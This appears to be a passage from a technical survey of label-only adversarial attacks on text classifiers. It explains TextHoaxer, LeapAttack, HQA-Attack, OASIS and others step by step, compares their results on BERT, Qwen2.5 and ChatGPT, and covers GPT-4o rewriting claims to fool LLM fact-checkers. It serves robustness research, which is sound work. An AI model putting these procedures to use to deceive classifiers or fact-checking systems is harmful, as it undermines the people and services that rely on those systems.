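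## Gradient estimates in word-embedding space: TextHoaxer and LeapAttack

HLBB uses many of its queries to maintain a population of texts. Two attacks from 2022 instead keep a single misclassified text and improve it with gradient estimates adapted from image attacks. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao et al., 2022) adapts the estimate from OPT, and *LeapAttack* (Ye, Chen et al., 2022), published later that year, adapts the one from HopSkipJump. Muchao Ye is the lead author of both papers, and Jinghui Chen, a co-author of *LeapAttack*, had previously co-written the image attack RayS.

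Both attacks begin with HLBB's random start, which determines whether they succeed. On the short film reviews in MR, this start cuts BERT's accuracy from 85.0% to 1.0%, whichever attack follows. The attacks' results differ only in how close they then bring the misclassified text to the original.

### Word replacements as vectors

Both attacks use counter-fitted word vectors, an embedding designed to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart. If H(w) is the vector for word w, then replacing w with s corresponds to a move of H(s) − H(w). This is the difference vector of the replacement. Stacking the difference vectors for every position in a text gives the perturbation matrix

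P = E′ − E

where the rows of E are the vectors of the original words and the rows of E′ are those of the altered text. If "comical and moving film" replaces "funny and touching film", P has four rows, and the rows for "and" and "film" are zero.

The matrix has the same shape for every altered version of a text, so an attacker can add noise to it or move it along a gradient, as with an image. But the result almost never corresponds to a real text, because each row has only about 50 permitted values, so the attacker also needs a rule for turning a vector back into a word. Image attacks don't require this step.

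### TextHoaxer

TextHoaxer looks for the matrix that minimises

−λ₁·sim(x, x′) + λ₂·Σ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃·Σ|γᵢ|, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The first term rewards similarity between the two whole texts, measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder. The second penalises each replacement for being far from the original word, where pᵢ is row i of P. The attack writes each row as a magnitude γᵢ times a direction ρᵢ, and the third term penalises the magnitudes so that fewer words change. The weights are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Ye and colleagues added the two penalties because optimising similarity alone could change words that the random start had left untouched.

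Each iteration works as follows.

1. Draw a matrix U of Gaussian noise and form V = P + βU, with β = 0.5.
2. Turn V into a text. Starting from the original, take the positions in order of the length of their rows in V, longest first. At each position, insert the allowed word whose vector lies nearest to eᵢ + vᵢ, where eᵢ is the original word's vector. Stop as soon as the model returns a wrong label.
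3. Compare the new text's similarity to the original with that of the current text. If the new text is more similar, move P along U, and otherwise move it the opposite way.
4. Adjust the magnitudes, using the effect of deleting each word to estimate how much it matters to the similarity.
5. Turn the updated P into a text, and keep it if it is the most similar misclassified text so far.

The gradient estimate in step 3, for row i, is

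gᵢ = −[sim(x, v′) − sim(x, x′)]/β · uᵢ

where v′ is the text from step 2. This is OPT's formula with negative similarity in place of the boundary distance, and Ye and colleagues cite OPT as their model. Step 2 does the job of OPT's search along a ray, since it changes one word after another until the label flips. The similarity at that point then indicates how far away the boundary is. The labels decide only where the replacement stops. They don't weight the directions, as they do in Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump.

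TextHoaxer's gradient estimate is much cruder than OPT's because it uses one random direction, while OPT averages 20. The estimated gradient therefore always points exactly along U or exactly against it. With the published step size of 0.3, a similarity gain of 0.05 moves P by only 0.03·U, compared with 0.5·U in the trial in step 1. Rounding to the nearest allowed word cancels small moves, so many of these updates probably change no words.

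The distance penalty may therefore account for much of the attack's progress. It shrinks every row by 6% per iteration, which halves a row in about 11 iterations if nothing else changes it. Once the original word is the nearest allowed word again, the attack restores it.

### LeapAttack

In *LeapAttack*, Ye and colleagues keep HopSkipJump's overall plan but replace its binary search, random directions and gradient step with operations on real words.

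1. Restore original words, as HLBB does, to get closer to the boundary.
2. For each word that is still changed, draw five words from its synonym set. Put each into the text with all the other words held fixed, and query the model.
3. Combine the five labels into a gradient estimate for that word.
4. Choose the synonym whose difference vector has the highest cosine similarity to the estimate.
5. Rebuild the text from the original by inserting the chosen words one at a time, stopping when the label is wrong. Return to step 1, for up to 100 iterations, and finally return the most similar misclassified text.

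The estimate for the word at position j is

gⱼ = 1/(k − 1) · Σ (μₗ − μ̄) · dₗ

where dₗ is the difference vector from the current word to the l-th synonym drawn, μₗ is +1 if the label stays wrong and −1 if it doesn't, μ̄ is the mean of the labels, and k is 5. This is HopSkipJump's estimator with difference vectors in place of random unit vectors.

LeapAttack and TextHoaxer estimate gradients of different quantities. LeapAttack estimates the gradient of the margin between the wrong class and the original one, so its new synonym should push the text further into the misclassified region. HopSkipJump also takes such a step before searching back towards the original. A larger margin should let the next round of restoration recover more words.

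Restoration also saves queries, because each round of estimates takes five queries for every word that is still changed.

### Where the estimator's conditions fail

HopSkipJump's guarantee rests on several conditions that LeapAttack doesn't meet. The table compares what the two attacks actually do.

| | HopSkipJump | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Fresh random vectors covering all orientations | Differences to words in a set of about 50 |
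| Labels per estimate | 100 or more for the whole image | 5 for each changed word |
| Length of trial steps | Equal, and shorter as the attack gets closer | Different for each synonym, and fixed by the embedding |
| Starting point | Extremely close to the boundary | At least one word away from it |
| Function | Margin that varies smoothly with pixel values | Margin that exists only for real texts |

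LeapAttack's gradient estimate suffers more from its short list of words than from the small number of labels. Counter-fitted vectors have 300 dimensions, so five uniformly random directions would typically give a cosine of about 0.1 with the true gradient, about five times what HopSkipJump gets from its first 100 labels on an ImageNet photograph. But HopSkipJump can keep drawing new directions, so its errors tend to cancel out. LeapAttack keeps drawing from the same list, so if that list is skewed, the estimate stays skewed even when the attacker tries every word on it.

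Suppose that the embedding has two dimensions and the true gradient for one word points along (1, 1). The attacker draws four synonyms whose difference vectors are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first and third lean towards the gradient, so the label stays wrong for those two, while the others bring back the correct label. The mean label is zero, and the weighted sum is

(2, 0) + (2, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) = (4, 2)

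The estimate therefore points along (2, 1), about 18 degrees from the true direction, because the longer difference vectors count for more. If all four had length 1, the sum would be (2, 2), which points in the true direction. But equal lengths wouldn't be enough if the synonyms were unevenly spread. A fifth synonym very close to (1, 0) would tilt the estimate towards (7, 5), about 9 degrees off.

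This tilt affects which word the attack chooses. The differences (2, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.71 with the true gradient. Their cosines with the estimate are 0.89 and 0.45, so LeapAttack picks (2, 0). That word may well increase the margin more, but it is twice as far from the current word in the embedding as the other candidate.

Step length is another problem for LeapAttack, because its steps are whole words and the attacker can't shorten them. Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump's gradient estimates with the network's real gradient on CIFAR-10 images, and found that the average cosine was highest at their recommended step length and lower when the steps were 10 or 100 times longer.

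Restoration doesn't put the text on the boundary either. If 90% of a word's synonyms keep the label wrong, all five labels will agree 59% of the time. The estimate is then zero, so LeapAttack uses five queries and leaves the word unchanged.

The smoothness condition is the hardest to justify because the target models don't use counter-fitted vectors as input. WordCNN and WordLSTM, the two smaller models in these experiments, use GloVe embeddings, and BERT has its own. A point between two counter-fitted vectors corresponds to no input that the target could classify, so the margin has no true gradient in that space. The example assumes a gradient of (1, 1) only for illustration. Dividing by k − 1 changes only the estimate's length, which does not affect the cosine rule. It does not make the estimate unbiased, although Ye and colleagues suggest that it does.

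### Virtual directions and real synonyms

Ye and colleagues criticise TextHoaxer for using "virtual" directions, random vectors that don't lead to particular words. They argue that rounding these vectors to the nearest allowed word reaches only some of the synonyms, so the estimate can't use the rest. LeapAttack instead tests real replacements and uses their exact difference vectors.

Rounding also causes TextHoaxer to attribute its results to the wrong direction. In the example above, if the noise moves the current word by (0.9, 0.9), the nearest allowed word is at (0, 1). TextHoaxer then measures the effect of moving along (0, 1) but records it as the effect of moving along (0.9, 0.9). LeapAttack avoids this error when it estimates the gradient, but makes a similar one when it turns the estimate back into a word.

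Each LeapAttack estimate uses five words from a synonym set of about 50, so the claim that it takes the whole set into account is too generous, although every word has a chance of being drawn. Neither paper reports how many different synonyms TextHoaxer reaches, so the size of the problem is unknown.

LeapAttack's better results don't prove that real directions work better, because the attacks also differ in what they estimate and in how they restore words. One LeapAttack experiment suggests that restoration matters more. Without the restoration step, LeapAttack's texts were less similar to the originals than TextHoaxer's on all five classification datasets, with WordCNN as the target. On Yelp reviews, similarity was 59.4% for LeapAttack without restoration, 81.3% for TextHoaxer and 86.2% for the full LeapAttack.

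### Results at different query budgets

With 1,000 queries against BERT on MR, TextHoaxer reached 67.3% similarity with 11.9% of words changed, while HLBB reached 62.5% with 14.5% changed. TextHoaxer also did better on the other seven datasets, but the gap was smaller on long reviews. On IMDB, it reached 84.7% similarity with 5.2% of words changed, compared with 83.2% and 5.6% for HLBB.

Ye and colleagues asked people to rank the outputs of six attacks on 20 texts by similarity to the original, and the average ranks were close. TextHoaxer and HLBB tied at 3.39, and the worst of the six averaged 3.67.

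In the LeapAttack experiments, each attack ran until it stopped improving. Each cell in the table gives three results for BERT: similarity, the share of words changed and the number of queries.

| Dataset | TextHoaxer | HLBB | LeapAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 67.3%, 11.8%, 800 | 64.8%, 13.4%, 1,905 | 68.0%, 10.4%, 750 |
| AG News | 63.8%, 15.7%, 1,400 | 68.9%, 12.8%, 7,137 | 69.9%, 10.9%, 2,572 |
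| Yahoo | 70.9%, 6.7%, 1,500 | 71.6%, 5.9%, 6,263 | 72.0%, 4.9%, 1,812 |
| Yelp | 74.6%, 9.3%, 1,381 | 78.4%, 7.1%, 10,431 | 80.5%, 6.0%, 2,908 |
| IMDB | 85.3%, 4.9%, 1,416 | 87.5%, 3.3%, 10,004 | 89.3%, 2.9%, 2,795 |

LeapAttack produces the best final texts on all five datasets. HLBB, the genetic search, overtakes TextHoaxer on every dataset except MR, but only after several times as many queries. TextHoaxer stops improving early, so its advantage over HLBB is mostly speed.

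When TextHoaxer stopped, LeapAttack was already ahead on AG News, Yelp and IMDB. On Yahoo, LeapAttack had changed fewer words, but its texts were slightly less similar to the originals (70.4% against 70.9%). The same split appeared on the three datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, for example, LeapAttack changed fewer words (15.9% against 16.4%), but its texts were less similar to the originals (36.2% against 38.9%).

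TextHoaxer has the advantage at smaller query budgets. The table shows the share of words changed in *LBA*'s comparison of the attacks on BERT, which counts the queries for the random start towards the budget. The last column shows LBA itself, which estimates no gradient and instead samples replacements at random, guided by which positions have flipped the label before.

| Dataset and budget | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | LBA |
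|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 31.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| MR, 150 | 24.1% | 15.8% | 14.7% | 12.1% |
| AG News, 100 | 39.3% | 25.4% | 31.8% | 14.3% |
| AG News, 300 | 29.0% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Yelp, 200 | 34.2% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 8.2% |
| Yelp, 600 | 20.2% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| IMDB, 400 | 22.9% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 4.2% |
| IMDB, 1,000 | 18.8% | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

TextHoaxer beats LeapAttack at the smallest budget on every dataset. At larger budgets LeapAttack overtakes it on the two short-text datasets but not on the long reviews, where each round of estimates takes more queries because more words are changed. LBA beats both everywhere. These figures are higher than those in the earlier papers (TextHoaxer's own paper gives 5.2% for IMDB at 1,000 queries), perhaps partly because of how each study counts the start. The similarity scores aren't comparable between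 the studies either. On MR, TextHoaxer scores 67% in its own paper and 85% in the *LBA* experiments, even though it changes more words in the latter.

Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries and reported much lower success rates, probably because they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the text lightly. Against BERT, both gradient attacks beat HLBB on two sets of short film reviews, MR and SST-2, but lost to it on Yelp, Yahoo and Amazon. On Yahoo, HLBB succeeded on 35.0% of texts, LeapAttack on 32.2% and TextHoaxer on 29.6%. Against Gemma 3, a recent language model, LeapAttack beat HLBB and TextHoaxer on all five datasets, though it led HLBB by only 0.1 percentage points on Yahoo. So gradient estimates don't reliably beat a genetic search like HLBB's when queries are very scarce.

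With small query budgets, the attacks also arguably change the meaning of many texts. In a test reported in *LBA*, ten volunteers labelled MR reviews that had been altered using 100 queries. They gave the original label to 66.0% of TextHoaxer's reviews and 67.5% of LeapAttack's. Some of the disagreement must come from reviews that were ambiguous before the attack, but many of the other reviews that lost their original label would not count as adversarial examples under the usual definition. On IMDB, where a few odd words matter less, the figures were 88.6% and 86.9%.

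The published examples include some strange replacements. In one, LeapAttack changes "day" to "jours", the French for "days", in a report on a high-school sports team, and the model's label changes from sports to world news. The attack succeeds because the correct label is still sports, but a reader would notice the French word.

### Is the estimated gradient accurate?

Ye and colleagues tested LeapAttack's gradient by replacing it with a random choice of synonym and keeping the restoration step. With WordCNN as the target, similarity fell on all five datasets, including from 78.9% to 70.5% on AG News and from 92.9% to 89.1% on IMDB. The labels evidently lead to better word choices than chance.

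That is weaker than showing that the estimate approximates a gradient. LeapAttack returns the best text from up to 100 iterations, so a rough preference for useful synonyms could be enough. The paper doesn't report either of two stricter controls. One would keep the averaging but shuffle the labels among the synonyms. The other would skip the averaging and choose the most similar synonym that had kept the label wrong.

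Another of its experiments suggests that accuracy isn't the explanation. If the synonyms behaved like random directions, drawing 10 per word instead of 3 would improve the cosine by about 80%. But with WordLSTM as the target, the results hardly differed, and the attack changed a slightly larger share of words with 10 draws than with 3 on all five datasets. Ye and colleagues interpret this as stability. It also suggests that a better estimate of this kind wouldn't improve the attack much, either because three labels already guide it well enough or because the bias from the synonym set remains.

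In *PAT*, the same group (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) soon criticized its own approach, arguing that gradient-based text attacks treat perturbations as Gaussian, as on images, and introduce errors when they map vectors back to words. PAT instead averages the vectors of the sampled synonyms that keep the label wrong, separately averages those that restore the correct label, and measures candidates along the line between the two averages.

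However, that line is parallel to LeapAttack's gradient estimate. If a of the k synonyms keep the label wrong and b don't, subtracting the mean gives the first group a weight of 2b/k each and the second group −2a/k. The weighted sum is therefore

(2ab/k) · (average of the first group − average of the second group)

In the earlier example the two averages are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and their difference is (2, 1), the direction LeapAttack found.

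PAT differs from LeapAttack in how it chooses the replacement word. LeapAttack takes the synonym best aligned with the estimate, however far away it is. PAT considers the synonyms that lie closer to the first average and takes the one nearest the estimated boundary that also keeps the label wrong when tested. With the same five draws and 100 iterations, PAT's texts were more similar to the originals and had fewer changed words than LeapAttack's on all five datasets and all three target models. On AG News with BERT, similarity rose from 69.9% to 72.4%, and the share of words changed fell from 10.9% to 9.7%. Both attacks estimate the same direction from a given set of labels, so the gain must come from how PAT uses it.

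Choosing a nearby word without the labels doesn't work. When PAT took the synonym closest to the original word in the embedding, similarity on AG News with WordCNN was 68.8%, compared with 70.9% for a random choice and 81.6% for PAT's usual method. Later attacks mostly abandon the gradient estimate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call it unreliable in *HQA-Attack*, although their attack still averages difference vectors between synonyms, weighted by similarity instead of labels.

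## Restoring words and combining attacks: text methods from TextHacker to OASIS

Most of the text attacks published since 2022 rely on restoring original words more than on gradient estimates.

### Learning which words matter

Labels are more informative near the decision boundary, in text as in images. Swapping one word in a misclassified text near the boundary often restores the correct label. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses these label changes to learn which words matter.

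TextHacker keeps a weight for every word in every synonym set, starting at zero. In each step, it takes up to five replaced words in a misclassified text, swaps each for either the original word or another synonym, and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, each new word gains 0.5 and the word it replaced loses 1. If the model returns the correct label, each new word loses 0.5 and the word it replaced gains 1.

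Suppose the model misclassifies "laughable and emotive film", and the attack swaps "laughable" for "comical". If the label stays wrong, the weights at that position sum to −0.5. The choice of word there seems to matter little, so the attack becomes more likely to revisit the position and try restoring the original word, "funny". If the correct label returns, the weights sum to +0.5 and the attack tends to leave the position alone. TextHacker also combines pairs of texts, as HLBB does, but uses the weights to choose between their words.

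On IMDB reviews, with BERT as the target and 2,000 queries, TextHacker succeeded 81.5% of the time and changed 3.4% of words, compared with 77.0% and 4.8% for HLBB. Without the weights it still succeeded 79.6% of the time but changed 6.2% of words, so the weights mainly reduce the number of words changed. They work best with a small population. TextHacker normally keeps four texts, and when Yu and colleagues gave it 30, as in HLBB, it changed 4.7% of words, almost as many as HLBB. A large population probably uses up the queries before the attack can benefit from what it learns.

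*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) ranks the words by importance before changing any of them. It makes as many copies of the original text as the text has words, masks random words in each copy, and queries the target model with them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance. The idea comes from LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions.

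This is similar to the image attacks. If the masks are independent, each coefficient is roughly proportional to the covariance between the label and the presence of that word. HopSkipJump's estimator computes the same kind of average, but with random directions instead of masks. Both methods fail when all the samples get the same label, which here makes every coefficient zero.

LimeAttack then replaces words in order of importance, carrying ten candidate texts from one step to the next, and stops when the label changes. It needs no random start. With 100 queries and at most 10% of words changed, it succeeded on 29.2% of MR reviews against BERT, slightly more than the 27.0% reached by the best of four earlier label-only attacks. Ranking the words made a larger difference. With 1,000 queries, it raised success on MR to 39.3%, from 30.1% when words were replaced in random order.

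Zhu and colleagues also had people label the reviews before and after the attack. These labels matched the dataset's for 81.2% of the original reviews and 76.7% of the altered ones, so most of the disagreement existed before the attack.

*LBA* (July 2026) also learns from past labels, but it scores each candidate first and usually discards low-scoring ones without querying the target model. This helps to explain its good results at small query budgets. The score combines the importance of the changed position with the text's similarity to the original, the number of changed words, grammatical errors and how predictable the text is to GPT-2, an older language model.

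### SSPAttack: moving words towards the original

*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) first restores as many of the original words as it can. For each word that is still replaced, it draws five synonyms and uses one that keeps the label wrong as an anchor. It then tests only the synonyms that are closer to the anchor than to the original word, in order of their similarity to the original. The first one that keeps the label wrong becomes the new replacement. This procedure takes the place of the binary search in an image attack.

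SSPAttack beat HLBB and TextHoaxer on all eight datasets in its first tests. On Yelp reviews, it changed 5.3% of words, compared with 7.0% for HLBB and 9.4% for TextHoaxer.

The query budgets for these figures are uncertain. HLBB's similarity on Yelp was 78.3%, compared with 78.4% after more than 10,000 queries in the LeapAttack experiments and only about 72% with 1,000 queries. Its results on the other classification datasets were nearly as close to the LeapAttack runs with more than 10,000 queries. HLBB therefore probably had far more than 1,000 queries here, which would explain why it beat TextHoaxer on four of the five classification datasets. SSPAttack may also have had more than 1,000.

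### HQA-Attack step by step

HQA-Attack, by largely the same group, keeps this general plan but restores words more thoroughly and chooses replacements differently.

1. **Random start.** Swap in random synonyms until the label changes, as HLBB does.
2. **Restoration.** Restore the original word that would make the text most similar to the original. If that brings back the correct label, try the next best word instead. After every success, recalculate the ranking. Stop when restoring any one of the remaining words would bring back the correct label.
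3. **Order.** Put the remaining replaced words in a random order that favours those closest in meaning to the words they replaced.
4. **Transition word.** For each position, draw five synonyms and query the text with each. Of those that keep the label wrong, take the one that makes the text most similar to the original.
5. **Direction.** Draw five synonyms of the transition word and calculate how each would change the text's similarity. Combine them into a direction in the word embedding.
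6. **Replacement.** From the original word's synonym set, choose the word that lies most nearly in that direction from the transition word and also keeps the label wrong.
7. **Rebuilding.** Start again from the original text and insert the chosen words one at a time until the label is wrong. Return to step 2.

When the budget runs out, the attack returns the most similar misclassified text it has found.

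HLBB ranks restorations only once and stops at the first failure. HQA-Attack's version can use many more queries, up to 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 for a text with 40 replaced words, although most texts should need far fewer.

The direction in step 5 is

u = Σ αⱼ · (vⱼ − v), with αⱼ = (sⱼ − s) / Σ|sₗ − s|

where v is the transition word's vector, s is the text's similarity to the original with that word in place, and vⱼ and sⱼ are the same quantities for the j-th synonym drawn. Suppose three synonyms differ from the transition word by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and change the similarity by +0.04, +0.02 and −0.02. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.25, so u is (0.75, 0.25). The attack then looks for a synonym in roughly that direction.

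Liu and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for unreliable gradient estimates, but HQA-Attack also estimates a gradient. It weights each trial direction by the resulting change in a score, as OPT and TextHoaxer do. However, its directions lead to real words and its score is the text's similarity to the original, so the estimate takes no queries. The attacker could also skip the direction, calculate the similarity for all 50 synonyms without queries, and test the best ones first, but this would take more computing time.

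### The comparison at 1,000 queries

The table shows results against BERT with 1,000 queries for every attack. Each cell gives the similarity to the original text, then the share of words changed.

| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 62.5%, 14.5% | 67.3%, 11.9% | 61.6%, 14.6% | 74.2%, 11.1% |
| AG News | 60.5%, 17.8% | 63.2%, 15.8% | 62.6%, 16.1% | 73.8%, 11.0% |
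| Yahoo | 68.7%, 7.5% | 70.2%, 6.8% | 66.7%, 7.4% | 76.4%, 5.6% |
| Yelp | 71.9%, 10.4% | 73.8%, 9.6% | 72.7%, 9.9% | 81.9%, 6.8% |
| IMDB | 83.2%, 5.6% | 84.7%, 5.2% | 84.0%, 5.0% | 89.2%, 3.6% |

HQA-Attack is best on both measures throughout, and also against WordCNN and WordLSTM and on three datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The main exception is Yahoo with two newer targets, T5 and DeBERTa. Against T5, HQA-Attack changed 10.4% of words and TextHoaxer 7.7%, although HQA-Attack's texts were still more similar to the originals. The pattern was the same against DeBERTa, but the differences were smaller.

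LeapAttack's results on MR in Liu and colleagues' comparison are suspicious, because its own paper reports much better ones with only about 750 queries (68.0% similarity, 10.4% of words changed). By those figures, LeapAttack changes fewer words than HQA-Attack on MR, though HQA-Attack still has the higher similarity. Some of HQA-Attack's lead therefore probably comes from how Liu and colleagues ran LeapAttack.

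### Are gradient estimates to blame?

HQA-Attack and LeapAttack differ in how they restore words, how they choose replacements and what they try to improve, so we can't tell from the comparison above which difference matters. In a more useful experiment, Liu and colleagues gave LeapAttack HQA-Attack's restoration step. In another, they kept HQA-Attack's restoration but picked replacement words at random from those that kept the label wrong. The table compares similarity to the original text, with WordCNN as the target.

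| Dataset | LeapAttack | LeapAttack with new restoration | New restoration with random words | Full HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 63.2% | 65.3% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| AG News | 72.0% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| Yahoo | 74.3% | 74.6% | 79.7% | 82.4% |
| Yelp | 80.1% | 81.5% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
| IMDB | 89.7% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 93.1% |

On every dataset, random words gave texts more similar to the originals than LeapAttack's gradient estimates did when both used the same restoration step. This supports the claim that estimating gradients is a poor use of a limited query budget. LeapAttack could instead use those queries to restore more words or test replacements.

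The success of random words in HQA-Attack doesn't show that LeapAttack's estimates are inaccurate, and nobody measured how accurate they are. The estimates point further into the misclassified region, so even a perfect one might lead to words that make the text less similar to the original. In the LeapAttack paper's test, the estimates did better than random synonyms. Both findings can be true if random words do well in HQA-Attack because the attacker checks each one against the target.

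HQA-Attack's method of choosing words adds only 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points over random choice, and some of that gain must come from the transition word rather than the direction. So I think the criticism applies more broadly, because estimating a direction of either kind seems to add little once an attack restores words thoroughly and checks its replacements.

### Running attacks one after another: OASIS

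If attacks fail on different texts, running several in turn should fool the model more often than running any one alone. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) tested this with seven attacks: TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, TextHacker, SSPAttack, HQA-Attack, LimeAttack and VIWHard. VIWHard uses a surrogate model to find important words, so OASIS isn't purely a direct attack on the target.

An OASIS chain is an ordered list of three different attacks chosen from seven, so there are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible chains. Each attack starts from the original text and can use the remaining queries from the chain's total of 1,000. The chain stops at the first misclassified text that has at most 10% of its words changed and a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original.

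Chen and colleagues searched for a good chain once, using a genetic algorithm on 100 MR reviews with BERT as the target. They looked for chains with high success rates and few changed words. A population of 30 over ten generations allows more tests than there are chains, so testing every chain, which they call impractical, would have taken about as much computation. The chosen chain was HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, then TextHacker.

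They reused this chain without changes on four other datasets and five other targets: WordCNN, WordLSTM, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5. It had the highest success rate in all 20 combinations of dataset and target. The median gain over the best single attack was 3.3 percentage points, and the gains ranged from 0.3 for WordLSTM on AG News to 15.8 for WordCNN on SST-2.

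The WordCNN result on SST-2 is the clearest sign that the attacks succeed on different texts. HQA-Attack alone fooled the model on 36.5% of texts and the chain fooled it on 52.3%, so VIWHard and TextHacker must have succeeded on many texts where HQA-Attack failed. By contrast, HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which all begin with the same kind of random start, largely succeeded on the same reviews among the 100 from MR.

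However, a second run of the same attack might also succeed where the first failed, because each run starts from different random words. OASIS doesn't allow a chain to repeat an attack, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of switching methods from the benefit of trying again. Running HQA-Attack three times within the same total budget would be a good control.

The evidence that the search found an especially good chain is weaker. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yahoo, the chain it found succeeded 56.5% of the time, while a chain of the three attacks that did best individually on MR succeeded 49.5% of the time. But that second chain also begins with HQA-Attack, which reached 55.8% by itself. Adding two attacks after it shouldn't reduce the success rate, unless HQA-Attack had fewer queries in the chain than alone.

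The limits on changed words and similarity also let through some poor texts. One successful example begins with the ungrammatical phrase "coldly are now two signs that".

### Prompted and fine-tuned Qwen2.5

Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 both zero-shot, where they prompted it for the class without training it on the task, and fine-tuned on labelled examples. They don't give the model's size, but it was probably one of the smaller versions, because they ran the experiments on a single consumer graphics card. The table shows success rates in per cent.

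| Attack | Zero-shot: SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 47.2 | 53.6 | 49.4 | 38.3 | 22.9 | 15.7 | 22.1 | 16.2 |
| VIWHard | 45.4 | 45.4 | 38.5 | 36.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| LeapAttack | 34.6 | 31.6 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 35.4 | 40.1 | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| HQA-Attack | 18.5 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 16.1 | 37.5 | 40.4 | 55.8 | 61.3 |
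| TextHacker | 17.1 | 19.5 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 18.7 | 15.7 | 23.3 | 32.0 |
| TextHoaxer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
| SSPAttack | 10.6 | 12.4 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 23.9 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 38.5 |
| OASIS chain | 48.7 | 60.4 | 51.5 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 56.5 | 64.2 |

The ranking of the attacks almost reverses between the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of the model. LimeAttack and VIWHard, which identify important words first, do best on the zero-shot version and are among the worst on the fine-tuned one. HQA-Attack shows the opposite pattern. Chen and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Heavily altered random starts may work poorly against a prompted model, but LeapAttack uses such a start and still does fairly well.

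The chain does well on both versions because it contains HQA-Attack and VIWHard. It leaves out LimeAttack, the best single attack on the zero-shot model, so a search on BERT may not find the best chain for a prompted language model.

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to fool on the two datasets with shorter texts, SST-2 and AG News, but easier to fool on Yahoo and Yelp. Qwen2.5 was also not clearly more robust than the much smaller DistilBERT, on which the chain's success rates were 44.8% for SST-2, 36.8% for AG News, 61.2% for Yahoo and 75.1% for Yelp.

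### Rewriting whole sentences

Synonym attacks keep the sentence structure and change one word at a time. A language model can instead rewrite the whole sentence. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (April 2026) tests this on fact-checking systems, which search for evidence about a claim and label it true or false. GPT-4o rewrote 500 political claims, with at most ten queries per claim and only the final label as feedback.

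The rewrites fooled a system built on GPT-4o-mini 40.3% of the time, one built on Qwen2-VL-72B 30.4% of the time, and Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web as it answers, 20.0% of the time. An older system that matches keywords failed on 97.0% of them.

Most of this success didn't depend on learning from the labels. When GPT-4o kept the same instructions for every attempt, the rates on the three newer systems were still 35.9%, 20.1% and 14.6%. Revising the instructions after each failure added 4 to 10 percentage points.

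Four older attacks that change words or characters succeeded at most 3.9% of the time on the newer systems. But they need scores, so the researchers ran them on a surrogate model and submitted the resulting texts to the real targets. The comparison left out HQA-Attack, LimeAttack and the other label-only attacks, most of which could hardly complete their first steps in ten queries. The result is good evidence for rewriting at very small query budgets, but it doesn't show that rewriting is better than synonym replacement in general.

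The rewrites also may not all keep the correct label. Successful ones often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A false claim that something happened can become true when it says only that it reportedly happened, and a fact-checker that then answers "true" is correct. The attack used GPT-4o and two similarity measures to check that the meaning was the same, but people didn't evaluate the successful rewrites.

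When GPT-4o simplified each text before the fact-checkers saw it, the success rates on the three newer systems fell to 20.8%, 10.6% and 10.4%.

### Which language models researchers have tested

The first tests on large language models date from 2023. Zhu and colleagues ran LimeAttack on GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, both prompted to classify 100 MR reviews. With 100 queries per review, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-3 and 25% against ChatGPT. More accurate models were generally harder to fool, and ChatGPT had labelled 92% of the original reviews correctly, compared with 82% for GPT-3.

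Since then, *LBA* has covered LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, Liang and colleagues have attacked Gemma 3, and OASIS has added Qwen2.5. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Sonar have been attacked only as parts of fact-checking systems, where a wrong label can come from the evidence search as well as from the model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies covers the leading models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in late 2026. Given the reversal on Qwen2.5, the attacks might rank in a different order on those models.

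## Learning which graph edges to change from label feedback

Dai, Li and colleagues fooled graph neural networks using only labels in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), three years before Mu and colleagues adapted an image attack to graphs. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes their attack, RL-S2V, as a variant of a 2017 method that trains a network to solve optimisation problems on graphs. Hanjun Dai and Le Song worked on both methods. RL-S2V isn't based on the Boundary Attack, which the 2018 paper doesn't cite.

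Most of the image and text attacks start from a misclassified input and work back towards the original. RL-S2V starts from the original graph and flips edges until it reaches a fixed limit, without searching for the decision boundary. It trains on many graphs to learn a rule for choosing edges, which it can then apply to graphs it hasn't seen.

### Choosing an edge as two nodes

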